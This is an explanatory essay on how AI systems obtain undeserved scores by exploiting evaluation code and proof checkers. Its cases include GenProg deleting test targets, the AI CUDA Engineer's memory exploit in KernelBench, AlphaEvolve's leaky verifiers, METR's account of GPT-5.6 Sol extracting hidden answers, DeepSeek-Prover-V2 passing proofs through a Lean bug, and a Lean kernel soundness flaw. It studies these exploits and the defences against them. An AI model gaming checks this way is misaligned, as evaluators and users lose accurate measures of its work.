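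Bugs that don't raise the score are also easy to overlook. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes agents that played Asterix almost perfectly, but whose scores climbed to a million and then collapsed to random values because the score counter rolled over. Two more of the 61 games tested had the same fault. The agents reached a real bug through skill, but it wasn't an exploit because it lowered their scores. Of the ten bugs that the Atari Compendium lists for Q\*bert, seven affect only pictures or sound, so a search that rewards points wouldn't favor them.

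Some exploits recur reliably. Lehman and colleagues say that robots in the video game NERO consistently evolved a wiggle that carried them up vertical walls because of a little-known bug in the game engine. In the Atari game Road Runner, according to *Trial without Error* (2017), reinforcement-learning agents are known for dying on purpose at a precise moment so that they can repeat part of an easy level. How often agents find a bug evidently varies widely between cases, and an average over famous examples wouldn't predict the rate for the next one.

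A better way to measure how often agents find game bugs is to plant bugs and count how often agents hit them. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) did this with performance bugs, which slow a game down. In CartPole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart, an agent trained only to play hit at least one of two planted bugs in a median of 706 episodes out of 1,000. The bugs were in places that ordinary play was likely to reach. An agent that was also rewarded for looking for bugs hit at least one in a median of 984. On a harder test, the ordinary agent hit bugs in an average of 5 episodes out of 1,000, and the agent with the extra reward did so in 102.

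## Scoring programs that accepted wrong answers

Proof checkers and the programs that score AI-written code evaluate a finished answer, whereas a game adds up a score while the agent plays. An early example of scoring finished code is GenProg, which used an evolutionary algorithm to repair faulty software. A user supplied a buggy program and a set of tests. GenProg varied the code, ran the tests on each version, and produced more offspring from the versions that passed more of them.

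MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Lehman and colleagues report that the tests checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg made the program always return an empty list. Like the sorting theorem described earlier, this misspecified reward didn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

In other experiments, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the target output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, but the researchers read them and found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted all the target files when it ran, and the test function gave full marks to every candidate when it had no file to compare with.

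Lehman and colleagues also classify this case as a misspecified fitness function, but it is closer to an implementation bug. The rule was to reward closeness to a target, and no output is close to a target that no longer exists, so the test function should have checked that the files were there. Selection can't have favoured the deletion, because the candidate that deleted the files scored no better than its rivals, but it only had to happen once. The deletion was possible because candidates ran with permission to change files that the scorer relied on. Lean has a similar weak point when a metaprogram runs in the same process as the kernel.

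GenProg also evaded a limit on processor time by producing programs that slept forever, and so used none. This was another misspecified reward, since the researchers wanted to stop programs from running indefinitely but measured only processor time.

### GPU programs that skipped the work

The Japanese start-up Sakana AI had similar trouble with the AI CUDA Engineer, which it announced in February 2025. The system uses language models to write fast programs for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most neural networks. CUDA is the chipmaker Nvidia's platform for writing such programs. Programmers call them kernels, but they are unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.

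Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, used a benchmark of 250 tasks called KernelBench. Each task is an operation written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Some are single steps, such as multiplying two matrices, and others are whole neural networks. For each task, the system worked roughly as follows:

1. A language model translated the PyTorch code into a CUDA program.
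2. Evaluation code ran both versions and compared their outputs. If these differed by more than a small tolerance, the model received a summary of the error and tried again.
3. Once a translation passed, several language models proposed faster versions, four at a time. Their prompt included up to five earlier programs that had passed, sorted from slowest to fastest.
4. The evaluation code tested and timed the new programs, and the system returned to step 3.

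A program's score was its speed-up, which is PyTorch's running time divided by the program's running time. A program that does nothing is extremely fast, and only the comparison in step 2 kept such programs from getting the highest scores.

Sakana claimed speed-ups "as high as 10—100x" (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2025). Lange and colleagues reported a median speed-up of only 1.52x on the 186 of 250 tasks where the system matched or beat PyTorch. They reported gains of 50x or more for a few operations, such as multiplication by a diagonal matrix.

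Four days after the date on the paper, Import AI reported that some of the programs were bogus. A Twitter user, @main_horse, had tested some of them and found that the system was cheating. An amended version of the paper credits this user and explains that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code". The exploit let a program avoid the correctness check in a small percentage of cases. The developers' own review had missed this, although the amended version says that they had checked their best programs for accuracy and for code that exploited the tests.

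Sakana's description doesn't include the exact mechanism, but the exploit fits a pattern described in *KernelBench v0.1*, a post from Scaling Intelligence Lab, the Stanford group that maintains the benchmark. The evaluation code runs the PyTorch version, which leaves the right answer in the GPU's memory. It then runs the submitted program, which sets aside space for its output and writes nothing there. If that space is the block that still holds PyTorch's answer, the evaluation code reads that answer as the program's output and finds no error. Overwriting the block with junk between the two runs would reveal that the program had written nothing.

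An exploit like this would also spread, because a program that does nothing would be the fastest on record once it passed, and step 3 would then show it to the language models as the best example so far. Finding such a program might not take long. Sakana's published archive holds 30,615 programs, or about 120 per task, and 17,481 of them had passed the comparison. A Q\*bert run needed hundreds of thousands of games, but its networks began with random movements, whereas a language model starts with information about how GPU programs handle memory.

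Scaling Intelligence Lab lists four common ways in which models get undeserved scores on KernelBench. Sorted by the type of fault, they are:

| What the submitted program does | Why it scores well | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Computes nothing | The evaluation code reads the answer that PyTorch left in memory | Implementation bug |
| Runs in a different queue of GPU work from the one the clock measures | The clock misses some of the work | Implementation bug |
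| Calls a ready-made library routine | The output is right, and the test doesn't require new CUDA code | Misspecified reward |
| Contains new CUDA code but never calls it | The output comes from simpler code, and again the test looks only at the output | Misspecified reward |

According to the lab, new exploits appeared even after it patched the known ones, and they were often harder to detect. It therefore recommends also checking whether a program's measured speed is physically possible, a test that doesn't depend on the evaluation code. For example, multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion operations of the relevant kind per second, so the multiplication takes at least 0.14 milliseconds. If a program appears to finish sooner, either the program or the timing is wrong. Proofs have no comparable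 physical limit to check them against.

### What was left of the speed-ups

Sakana AI apologised and promised a revision in a statement reprinted in the trade-press article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company added that the system could also find exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Its chief executive told Nikkei Asia that the gains would probably be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That means speed-ups of 1.1 to 2 times instead of 10 to 100.

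In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues released *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) lists as the revised version of the February paper. They ran a new version of the system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13, which fell to 1.49 when they left out tasks they considered contaminated. Because this was a new experiment, the figures don't show how much of February's gains were real, but they do show how much flawed tasks can inflate an average.

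Two of the flawed tasks could give misleading scores even when the evaluation code worked perfectly and the program's answer was right. The first was multiplication by a diagonal matrix, where the new program was 51 times as fast as PyTorch. A diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere except on the diagonal. Multiplying two ordinary matrices with 1,000 rows and columns takes a billion multiplications, but if one of them is diagonal, each row of the other can be multiplied by a single number, which takes only a million. The task's PyTorch code treated the diagonal matrix as an ordinary one. Any competent programmer could have written the faster version, so the score mostly measured how bad the baseline was. This probably also explains the gain of at least 50 times that the February paper reported for the same operation.

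On the second task, the new program was 124 times as fast. The task runs a costly operation called a convolution, averages the results down to one number at each position, and then applies softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

softmax(xᵢ) = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))

The softmax of a list with only one number is exp(x₁)/exp(x₁) = 1, whatever x₁ is. The remaining steps turn the 1 into another constant, so the convolution doesn't affect the output. The program just used 1. Its code still contains the convolution loops, but nothing uses their result, so a compiler can delete them.

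In both cases the reward was misspecified, which a proof checker couldn't have prevented. Rounding aside, the second program gives the same result as the PyTorch code for every input, so their equivalence is a theorem. The person who wrote the task wanted a fast convolution, but the PyTorch code they specified always outputs a constant.

These two results alone would add almost 0.9 to an average over 200 tasks. Lange and colleagues flagged more than 80 of the 200 tasks as compromised, most of them because a language model judged the PyTorch code to be inefficient. Other tasks had correct answers so close to zero that the comparison could not detect small errors. If every correct value lies between −0.01 and 0.01 and the comparison tolerates errors of 0.01, a program that outputs only zeros will pass. The replacement benchmark tries several input sizes and starting values, and the system's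 best speed-up on it was about 2.5.

Later researchers still treat the February archive with suspicion. For a comparison on 59 problems, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed the fastest supposedly correct program for each problem for signs of gaming, and replaced any that failed with the next fastest. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* is more systematic. It follows thousands of runs by three frontier models and also scores their code on tasks that the agents can't see. An agent that improves its visible score but not its hidden one is gaming the visible tests. Unlike the anecdotes about evolution, such a study can measure how often this happens because it counts every run.

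### A constraint that holds only at the points checked

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, applies a similar search to mathematics. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems. Most of these can be treated as a search for an object with some extreme property, such as a very dense packing. A language model rewrites some of the better programs found so far. A scoring program, which the user normally supplies, then runs and scores each new version.

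In the mode they used most, the evolved programs are search procedures. Each one gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and is scored on the best object it finds. One call to the language model can thus start a search through millions of candidates. This makes the verifier, the part of the scoring program that decides whether an object satisfies the constraints, much easier to exploit than one would expect from the number of language-model calls. An experiment may need only a few thousand calls, but the verifier may have to judge billions of objects.

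Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. One kind of loophole was a "leaky verifier" that checked a constraint on a whole object, such as positivity, only at separate points. Another was reliance on unreliable answers from cheap language models.

One of the 67 problems asks for the largest constant C for which a certain inequality holds for every nonnegative function. Any such function gives an upper limit on C, and the best published limit was 1.50992. A function that is negative anywhere gives no limit. The verifier therefore has to confirm that the function is nonnegative at infinitely many points, but a simple program can check only finitely many.

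A smaller problem shows what can go wrong. Take the function

f(x) = x² − 0.9x + c

for x between 0 and 1, and make c as small as possible without letting f(x) fall below zero. Completing the square gives

f(x) = (x − 0.45)² + c − 0.2025

The lowest point is at x = 0.45, so the right answer is c = 0.2025. Now suppose that the verifier checks only x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For c = 0.2 it calculates:

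| x | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

None of these values is negative, so the verifier accepts c = 0.2, even though f(0.45) = −0.0025. The search has beaten the best valid answer by about 1 per cent with a function that breaks the constraint. It can get there in small steps, because every reduction in c from 0.3 to 0.2025 is a real improvement and the score keeps improving when c falls below 0.2025. A search could also reach the extra energy from Sims's time steps gradually.

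A finer grid reduces the error in this example. If the search can also change the coefficient 0.9, and the grid points are h apart, a curve of this shape can dip at most h²/4 below zero and still pass the check. Spacing the points 0.01 apart instead of 0.1 reduces the largest possible dip from 0.0025 to 0.000025. This limit exists only because x² curves gently. The function −A sin²(10πx) is zero at all eleven points of the original grid and negative everywhere between them, however large A is. A search that can choose such functions, and is rewarded for making them more negative, can improve its score without limit.

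Allowing for rounding error also lets wrong answers pass, but by a smaller margin. A value that should be exactly zero can come out slightly negative on a computer, so verifiers often tolerate violations of, say, one billionth. With that tolerance, c could be one billionth below 0.2025 and pass even a verifier that checked x = 0.45.

Exact arithmetic avoids rounding by using fractions. The completed square shows that f is never negative if and only if c is at least 0.2025, or 81/400. A verifier that uses this rule can reject c = 0.2, which is 80/400, without checking any points. Many constraints have no known rule like this, but interval arithmetic can help by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. If x is between 0.4 and 0.5, then x² is between 0.16 and 0.25, and 0.9x is between 0.36 and 0.45. With c = 0.2, f(x) therefore lies between −0.09 and 0.09. The verifier accepts only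 if the lower end is zero or more for every piece of the range from 0 to 1. It rounds lower ends down and upper ends up, so a rounding error can't hide a violation.

However, interval arithmetic can reject good answers. With c = 0.21, f never goes below 0.0075, but the calculation for x between 0.4 and 0.5 gives a lower bound of −0.08. Cutting the range from 0 to 1 into 200 equal pieces solves this, because the lower bound is then at least 0.003 for every piece. For c = 0.2025, the exact optimum, no number of pieces is enough. A search that uses such a verifier has to accept a slightly worse answer, but this is usually worthwhile because the answer is certain to be valid.

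A check on a grid is an implementation bug for the same reason that Sims's coarse time steps were. The mathematical problem requires that f(x) not be negative for any x, and the program accepts functions that break this rule. The programmer may well have chosen the approximation to save time. Proof kernels apply exact rules to symbols and have no grid or tolerance, so this fault has no direct counterpart in them.

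Problems about whole numbers have the same gap between some cases and all cases. AlphaEvolve looked for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a kind of geometry that depends on a prime number. The scoring program averaged the sizes of the sets over many large primes, so a good score did not guarantee small sets for other primes. Georgiev and colleagues asked a second AI system, Deep Think, for a proof and a formula for the size, and compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. In one instance, a third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into Lean code. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians checked it by hand. Lean was used only after AlphaEvolve's search was over, so the search had no opportunity to exploit bugs in Lean's kernel.

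Georgiev and colleagues also found that smoother scores sometimes made the search faster and more successful. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, they used a score based on distances, which also rewards arrangements that are nearly right, instead of counting the touching cylinders and rejecting every illegal arrangement. A smooth score can also lead a search towards a leak in the verifier, as it does with c above.

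### When cheating changes the measurement

Newer language-model agents can write and run code while working on a task, sometimes on the same computer that holds the tests. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that this gives them very flexible ways to get around a task, and that models may have learned some of these during training. It wants scoring functions to capture what the evaluator intends, which mainly addresses misspecified rewards, and to resist subversion, which mainly addresses implementation bugs.

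METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than it had for any other public model in the same set-up. It counts exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment as cheating, along with using any strategy that the task forbids.

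METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting these attempts as successes raises the figure to more than 270 hours. Excluding these attempts gives 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data.

The choice matters so much because of these long tasks. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to one half. If a model cheats on the longest tasks and the cheating counts as success, its success rate may not fall that far anywhere in the test, and METR then has to extrapolate beyond the tasks it has. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it thinks the model's abilities in software and research are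 not far beyond those of its best rivals, which makes 270 hours hard to believe. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

METR describes two examples of cheating. In one, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests. In the other, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Both are closer to implementation bugs than to misspecified rewards, since the environment was supposed to keep this material secret but didn't.

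Neither case needed generations of selection during the test. METR saw the model reason about the evaluation environment, and a model that can do this may need only a handful of attempts to find a fault that blind search would take millions to hit. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat, so the rate doesn't depend only on the model.

The two examples are weaker evidence about proof kernels than about scoring in general. A model that steals the expected answer may well submit a correct one, and METR objects to how the model got it. A correct proof would still be valid if a model had stolen it. To exploit a proof checker, an AI prover has to get credit for an invalid proof, as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did when Lean failed to report an error.

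## DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the error Lean did not report

At the end of April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a pair of language models with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters that write Lean proofs. Within two days, readers found that three of the published proofs proved nothing. Lean had printed no error for them, and DeepSeek's software had counted them as correct, even though Lean's kernel had never received them.

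### What earned the reward

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of training, both of which relied on Lean to check proofs. In expert iteration, the current model attempts problems that earlier versions failed to solve, and the proofs Lean accepts join the training data for the next version. To make hard problems easier, a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, split them into steps and wrote a sketch with `sorry` in place of each missing proof. (`sorry` is a placeholder that closes any goal, and Lean normally warns that a theorem uses it.) A 7-billion-parameter prover then tried to fill in the missing proofs.

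The model then went through reinforcement learning. In each round it wrote 8,192 proofs, 32 for each of 256 problems. A proof received a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 if not. Early in training, an additional reward encouraged the model to follow the steps it had planned. The small model learned from the large model's attempts and from proofs collected during expert iteration, then went through the same reinforcement learning.

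The clearest account of what counted as verified is in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread that Jiang (2025) started on the Lean community's chat site. Huajian Xin, a co-author of the paper, explained there that the previous version's checking program relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new version should use the same program. In effect, a proof passed if Lean processed the file without printing an error or a warning about `sorry`.

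### How the error disappeared

All three faulty proofs use `apply?`, a tactic that searches Lean's library for lemmas that might help with the current goal. It is meant for people working in an editor. If no lemma finishes the goal, `apply?` lists suggestions and fills the gap with a placeholder so the user can continue the rest of the proof. A finished proof that still contains `apply?` usually has a gap.

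Lean should have reported the hole. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, worked out why it didn't. The proofs also contained an error about universes, the levels into which Lean sorts its types to avoid paradoxes such as a set of all sets. In the Putnam proofs this error came from `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that turns a cardinal number (the size of a possibly infinite set) into an ordinary whole number. Lean has a separate type of cardinals for each universe, and nothing in the proofs settled which one the model meant. In Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, the two faults combined as follows:

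1. `apply?` found no lemma that finished the goal and inserted a "synthetic" placeholder, the kind Lean uses to keep going after an error. Code that inserts one is supposed to report an error first, but `apply?` didn't.
2. The elaborator noticed a universe level that didn't belong to the theorem's statement, and raised an error whose message contained the placeholder.
3. Lean hides messages that contain synthetic placeholders, because they are normally just consequences of an error it has already reported. It therefore hid this one.
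4. The hidden error still stopped work on the theorem. Lean never sent it to the kernel, never added it to the environment (its record of definitions and theorems), and never reached the point at which it would have warned about `sorry`.

Either fault alone would have produced a message. Without the universe error, Lean would have warned about `sorry`. If the proof had used an ordinary `sorry` instead of `apply?`, Lean would have printed the universe error.

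Zhu reduced the problem to a tiny file that appeared to prove `False`. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, then showed that a later theorem couldn't use the result, because Lean reported its name as unknown. Morrison therefore called the fault a user interface bug rather than a soundness bug, which would have let Lean accept the later theorem.

DeepSeek's checker was also at fault, because it accepted a proof as valid when no errors were reported. The test function that gave full marks to a candidate that had deleted the target files had much the same flaw.

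Lean 4.9.0 was about ten months old by then. Lean printed the missing messages from version 4.13 onward, because its developers had moved the universe check to a later stage and let the elaborator continue after a failure. Zhu found a variant of the bug that still worked in the newest version, and the developers fixed it within days.

### How readers found it

The paper's appendix included the faulty Putnam proofs as examples of the small model's skill. On 1 May a reader, Wang Jingting, noticed that both used `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove nothing of substance. Jason Rute, an AI researcher, added that one proof ignored most of its assumptions.

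That proof was for a 2005 problem from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. The problem concerns an n-by-n matrix of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually orthogonal, and asks for a proof that if the matrix contains an a-by-b block of 1s, then ab is at most n. The model's proof rewrites ab as a cardinal converted to a whole number, does the same with n, and leaves the inequality between them, which is what the problem asks to prove, to `apply?`.

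Finding the cause was harder. Auguste Poiroux checked all of DeepSeek's released solutions to miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 mostly school-level competition problems, and at first reported no issues because his tool relied on the same missing warning. Another participant then pointed out a solution that used `apply?`. People blamed the program that passes files to Lean, then a limit on how many messages an editor shows, before Zhu traced the fault to Lean itself.

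The usual ways of checking a Lean proof gave these results for the faulty proofs in Lean 4.9.0:

| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open the file in an editor | No error or `sorry` warning | Lean hid the error |
| Build the whole project | Success | Lean hid the error |
| Re-check stored theorems with lean4checker | Success | Lean had stored no theorem to re-check |
| Ask Lean which axioms the theorem uses | Unknown name | The theorem didn't exist |
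| Run an autograder made for students' homework | Theorem not found | It looked for the theorem by name |
| Run SafeVerify, which compares a proof with a reference file | Theorem not found | It looked for the theorem by name |

Checking that the intended theorem exists after Lean has processed the file would have been enough to catch the problem. Morrison considered this check the responsibility of anyone who runs an AI prover or grades students, because a file can also redefine the command that introduces theorems to do nothing, and Lean will then accept any "theorem" without reporting an error.

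The check that lists axioms caught the fault only by accident. Rute (2025) points out in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that the check is meant to show whether a theorem depends on `sorry`, and that here it failed because there was no theorem to examine. Upgrading Lean would not have made the check fully reliable, because Zhu found while investigating that in Lean 4.19.0 the same command could report that an unproved theorem used no axioms, although Lean did print an error when it processed that theorem.

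### Which results changed

The miniF2F results barely changed. DeepSeek had released solutions to 217 of the 244 test problems and 222 of the 244 validation problems. A text search found `apply?` in only one of these 439 files, a validation problem about the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The others passed when participants re-checked them, although one needed an unusual amount of memory. The headline score of 88.9 per cent covered only the test problems, so it did not change.

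PutnamBench, a collection of formalized Putnam problems, needed more correction. Ren and colleagues had originally reported these numbers of solved problems out of 658, depending on how many attempts the model made at each one:

| Model | 32 attempts | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, proof only | 11 | 15 | 23 |
| Large, proof only | 9 | 11 | 16 |
| Small, with written reasoning | 9 | 10 | 11 |
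| Large, with written reasoning | 22 | 33 | 49 |

The top row is odd because the small model did best without reasoning and beat the large model in the same mode, whereas on the paper's other benchmarks the large model generally beat the small one and written reasoning helped. The small model also solved 13 problems that the large model had not, raising the combined total to 62. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", Ren and colleagues put this down to the small model's frequent use of `Cardinal.toNat` and a related lemma. They thought the technique helped with problems that need "nuanced manipulation of cardinal values", and noted that the large model didn't use it.

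George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, ran the large model's 49 proofs through SafeVerify, and all passed. He still reduced the score to 47 out of 657 in June, because two of the formal statements were much easier than the real problems. DeepSeek revised its paper in the summer. According to Jiang's thread, DeepSeek acknowledged in the new version that the small model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. It also lowered one miniF2F validation result from 18 out of 18 to 17 out of 18 and removed the faulty proof from its published solutions.

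### Did training teach the trick?

Training may have rewarded the pattern and made it more common. Or the model may have written it only occasionally, and the faulty checker accepted those few attempts among thousands of failures. If a prover writes such a proof in one attempt in 1,000, then 1,024 attempts at a problem have about a 64 per cent chance of including one. A single accepted attempt counts as a solution, so a score based on that many attempts can't show whether the model writes such proofs often or rarely.

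Some evidence suggests that the model habitually combined `apply?` with `Cardinal.toNat`. Xin had never seen `apply?` in proofs from the previous version, which used the same testing environment. Zhu at first thought the combination was a coincidence, but he changed his mind because `Cardinal.toNat` appeared "completely out of the blue" in a problem about ordinary whole numbers. Converting a number to a cardinal and back achieves nothing mathematically, but it triggered the universe error.

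The faulty miniF2F proof probably dates from expert iteration, when a 7-billion-parameter prover was filling in the steps. If so, DeepSeek's procedure would have added it to the training data as a success, and the bug would have affected training as well as the final tests. The original paper's table lists the validation problems solved during expert iteration separately from two that the large model solved afterwards, and both of those are in a different category from the problem with the faulty proof. A participant in Jiang's thread instead inferred from the changed score that the large model had written the proof.

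Still, the model can't have learned the trick thoroughly. In Lean 4.9.0 the same two ingredients would have "proved" almost any theorem, including `False`, so a prover that reliably used them could have passed nearly all of PutnamBench in a few attempts. The small model passed only 11 problems with 32 attempts and 23 with 1,024. Rute was surprised that it didn't use `apply?` more often. Another participant suggested that training had stopped before the model came to use the trick regularly.

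It is also unclear which stage of training was responsible. Ren and colleagues credit reinforcement learning, but they describe that stage as improving the mode with written reasoning, and the odd scores came from the other mode. The small model learned to write proofs without reasoning partly by imitating proofs from expert iteration, but the large model also trained on such proofs and apparently didn't acquire the habit. Reinforcement learning in one mode could also have affected the other, since both use the same network. Counting `apply?` in proofs from successive stages of training would help settle this, but the original paper doesn't report those counts.

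*LeanTree* (2025), which presents a tool for proof search, is rightly cautious and suggests only that the small model "might have learned" to exploit the tactic. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) concludes that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". At least three faulty proofs are not enough to support that conclusion, especially since this loophole could have increased the reward on almost every problem and the model mostly did not use it.

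Training seems likely to have reinforced the exploit somewhat, and finding it wouldn't have required an extraordinary search. `apply?` can produce a valid proof when one of the lemmas it finds finishes the goal, so the model could have kept using it because it sometimes led to valid proofs. The model then only had to make a universe error in the same proof. As with Feldt's braking programs, the score gave no credit for getting close, but a prover might write both `apply?` and a universe error while trying to solve the problem.

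The published small model still writes proofs of this kind. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes the model's attempt at a 1997 Putnam problem, which tries a series of ordinary tactics and falls back on `apply?` if they fail. The proof passed a scan for the word `sorry`, but an axiom check showed that it depended on a placeholder. When the researchers removed the `apply?` branch, the file no longer compiled. The paper attributes this to the same bug, but here the theorem must have been in the environment, since Lean could list its axioms. Checking that the theorem existed would therefore not have caught this proof. The result shows that the finished model still tends to write such proofs, or at least can, but a search that favours accepted proofs had again helped select this one.

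### Other provers and their checkers

The Chinese company Meituan had to guard against different tricks when it trained a 560-billion-parameter prover. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) lists proofs that changed the theorem's conditions, added new axioms, or used a special context for compiling the file. None of these requires a kernel bug, and a proof of an altered theorem can also pass a check that looks only for the theorem's name. Meituan's software therefore parses the original statement and the submitted file into syntax trees and requires the statement to match.

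This resembles the benchmark errors that reduced DeepSeek's Putnam score, except that here the prover changes the statement. A badly formalized benchmark already contains the mistake. For example, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved a miniF2F problem with contradictory assumptions, which Zhu reported in *ProverBench*, a thread that Rute (2025) started. Rute recalled in Jiang's thread that Graph2Tac, an earlier prover he had worked on, had come across an axiom of `False` that his team hadn't thought to check for.

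In response to the DeepSeek case, *LeanTree* bans `apply?` by default, which closes one loophole. *Prover Agent* (2025) took its DeepSeek figures from the corrected paper and re-ran another prover's tests to avoid faults in checking. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend an up-to-date Lean, an axiom check and the strictest available verification in the training reward itself. A participant in Rute's thread had given similar advice in May 2025. He conceded that strict checking slows training, but said that a team that finds an exploit afterwards has already spent the computing time.

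## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a faulty proof that the Collatz conjecture is false, and Lean's kernel accepted it. DeepSeek's faulty proofs never reached the kernel. Kumar is a co-author of Candle, a proof checker that comes with a machine-checked proof of its own correctness.

Collatz conjectured that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post written shortly after the disproof appeared, points out that the question has been open for nearly a century and attracts both serious mathematicians and cranks.

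A valid disproof would have to show that some starting number never reaches 1. Kumar's file didn't need to, because it used a kernel bug that can produce a proof of `False`, from which any statement follows.

### From repository to patch

Kumar produced the file with AI assistance, according to the postmortem by Lean's developers that skybrian excerpted. The file contained no `sorry`. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False` and reported the fault as issue 14576 in Lean's public bug tracker. The developers pushed a fix one hour later. Joachim Breitner, who works for the non-profit that develops Lean, reviewed the fix and suggested improvements before they merged it. The developers released the repaired kernel as Lean 4.32.2 the same day and included the fix in the next regular version, 4.33.0, on 10 August.

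In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) warned a security mailing list about the fault on 2 August. He wrote that no stable release contained the fix yet, but he seems to have overlooked 4.32.2. He also produced a file that proves 0 = 1 in Lean 4.31.0 with kernel checking at its strictest setting. Lean reported that the theorem depended on no axioms, and the tool that replays stored theorems through the kernel accepted it too.

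In the DeepSeek case, listing the axioms in Lean exposed the problem because the theorem didn't exist. In the Collatz disproof, the kernel had checked the theorem, and listing its axioms or replaying it couldn't expose the problem because both rely on the kernel being right.

### Inductive types and nesting

The fault was in the way the kernel checked new data types. Most data types in Lean are inductive types, which people define by listing every way of making a value. Each way is called a constructor. Lists, for example, have two:

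```
inductive List (α : Type) where
  | nil  : List α
  | cons : α → List α → List α
```

`nil` is the empty list, and `cons` makes a longer list by putting an item in front of an existing one. The parameter α stands for the type of the items, so `List Nat` is the type of lists of whole numbers.

The kernel can't accept every definition of this kind, because some lead to contradictions. Suppose someone could define a type `Bad` whose only constructor makes a value of `Bad` from a proof that `Bad` has no values. Any value of `Bad` would then contain a proof that it can't exist, so `Bad` has no values. But the constructor could use the proof of that to make one, which is a contradiction. Lean's kernel therefore restricts where a type may appear in its own constructors, which rules out `Bad` but still allows `List`.

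Checking gets harder when the new type appears inside another type. A tree can be defined as a node with a list of smaller trees below it:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

This is a nested inductive type. Whether it is safe depends on what `List` does with its parameter. To find out, the kernel makes an auxiliary type by copying the constructors of `List` and writing `Tree` wherever they have α. Call this type `TreeList`. The kernel now has two types that refer to each other, with nothing nested:

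```
node : TreeList → Tree
nil  : TreeList
cons : Tree → TreeList → TreeList
```

It checks this pair by the ordinary rules. If the pair passes, it changes `TreeList` back to `List Tree` and stores the definition.

### The argument that dropped out

That procedure works for lists because α appears in what `cons` takes. But a type can also have a phantom parameter, which none of its constructors use in their fields. Programmers use phantom parameters as labels, for instance to stop anyone from adding euros to dollars. In this example, n is a phantom parameter:

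```
inductive Tagged (α : Type) (n : Nat) where
  | mk : α → Tagged α n
```

We can now define a type `Box` with a constructor that takes a `Tagged Box 7`. The kernel makes an auxiliary type, `TaggedBox`, whose only constructor turns a `Box` into a `TaggedBox`, so the 7 no longer appears. The kernel then checked `TaggedBox` but never checked that 7 was a whole number, which the definition of `Tagged` requires.

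This does no harm with a 7, but a badly typed expression in the same place would also disappear before the check. When the kernel changed `TaggedBox` back, it would store a definition containing that expression and treat the whole definition as verified. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, which developers derived from Kumar's repository to test checkers, states the rule the kernel had failed to enforce: a checker must make sure that such an argument is well typed even though it doesn't occur in the auxiliary type.

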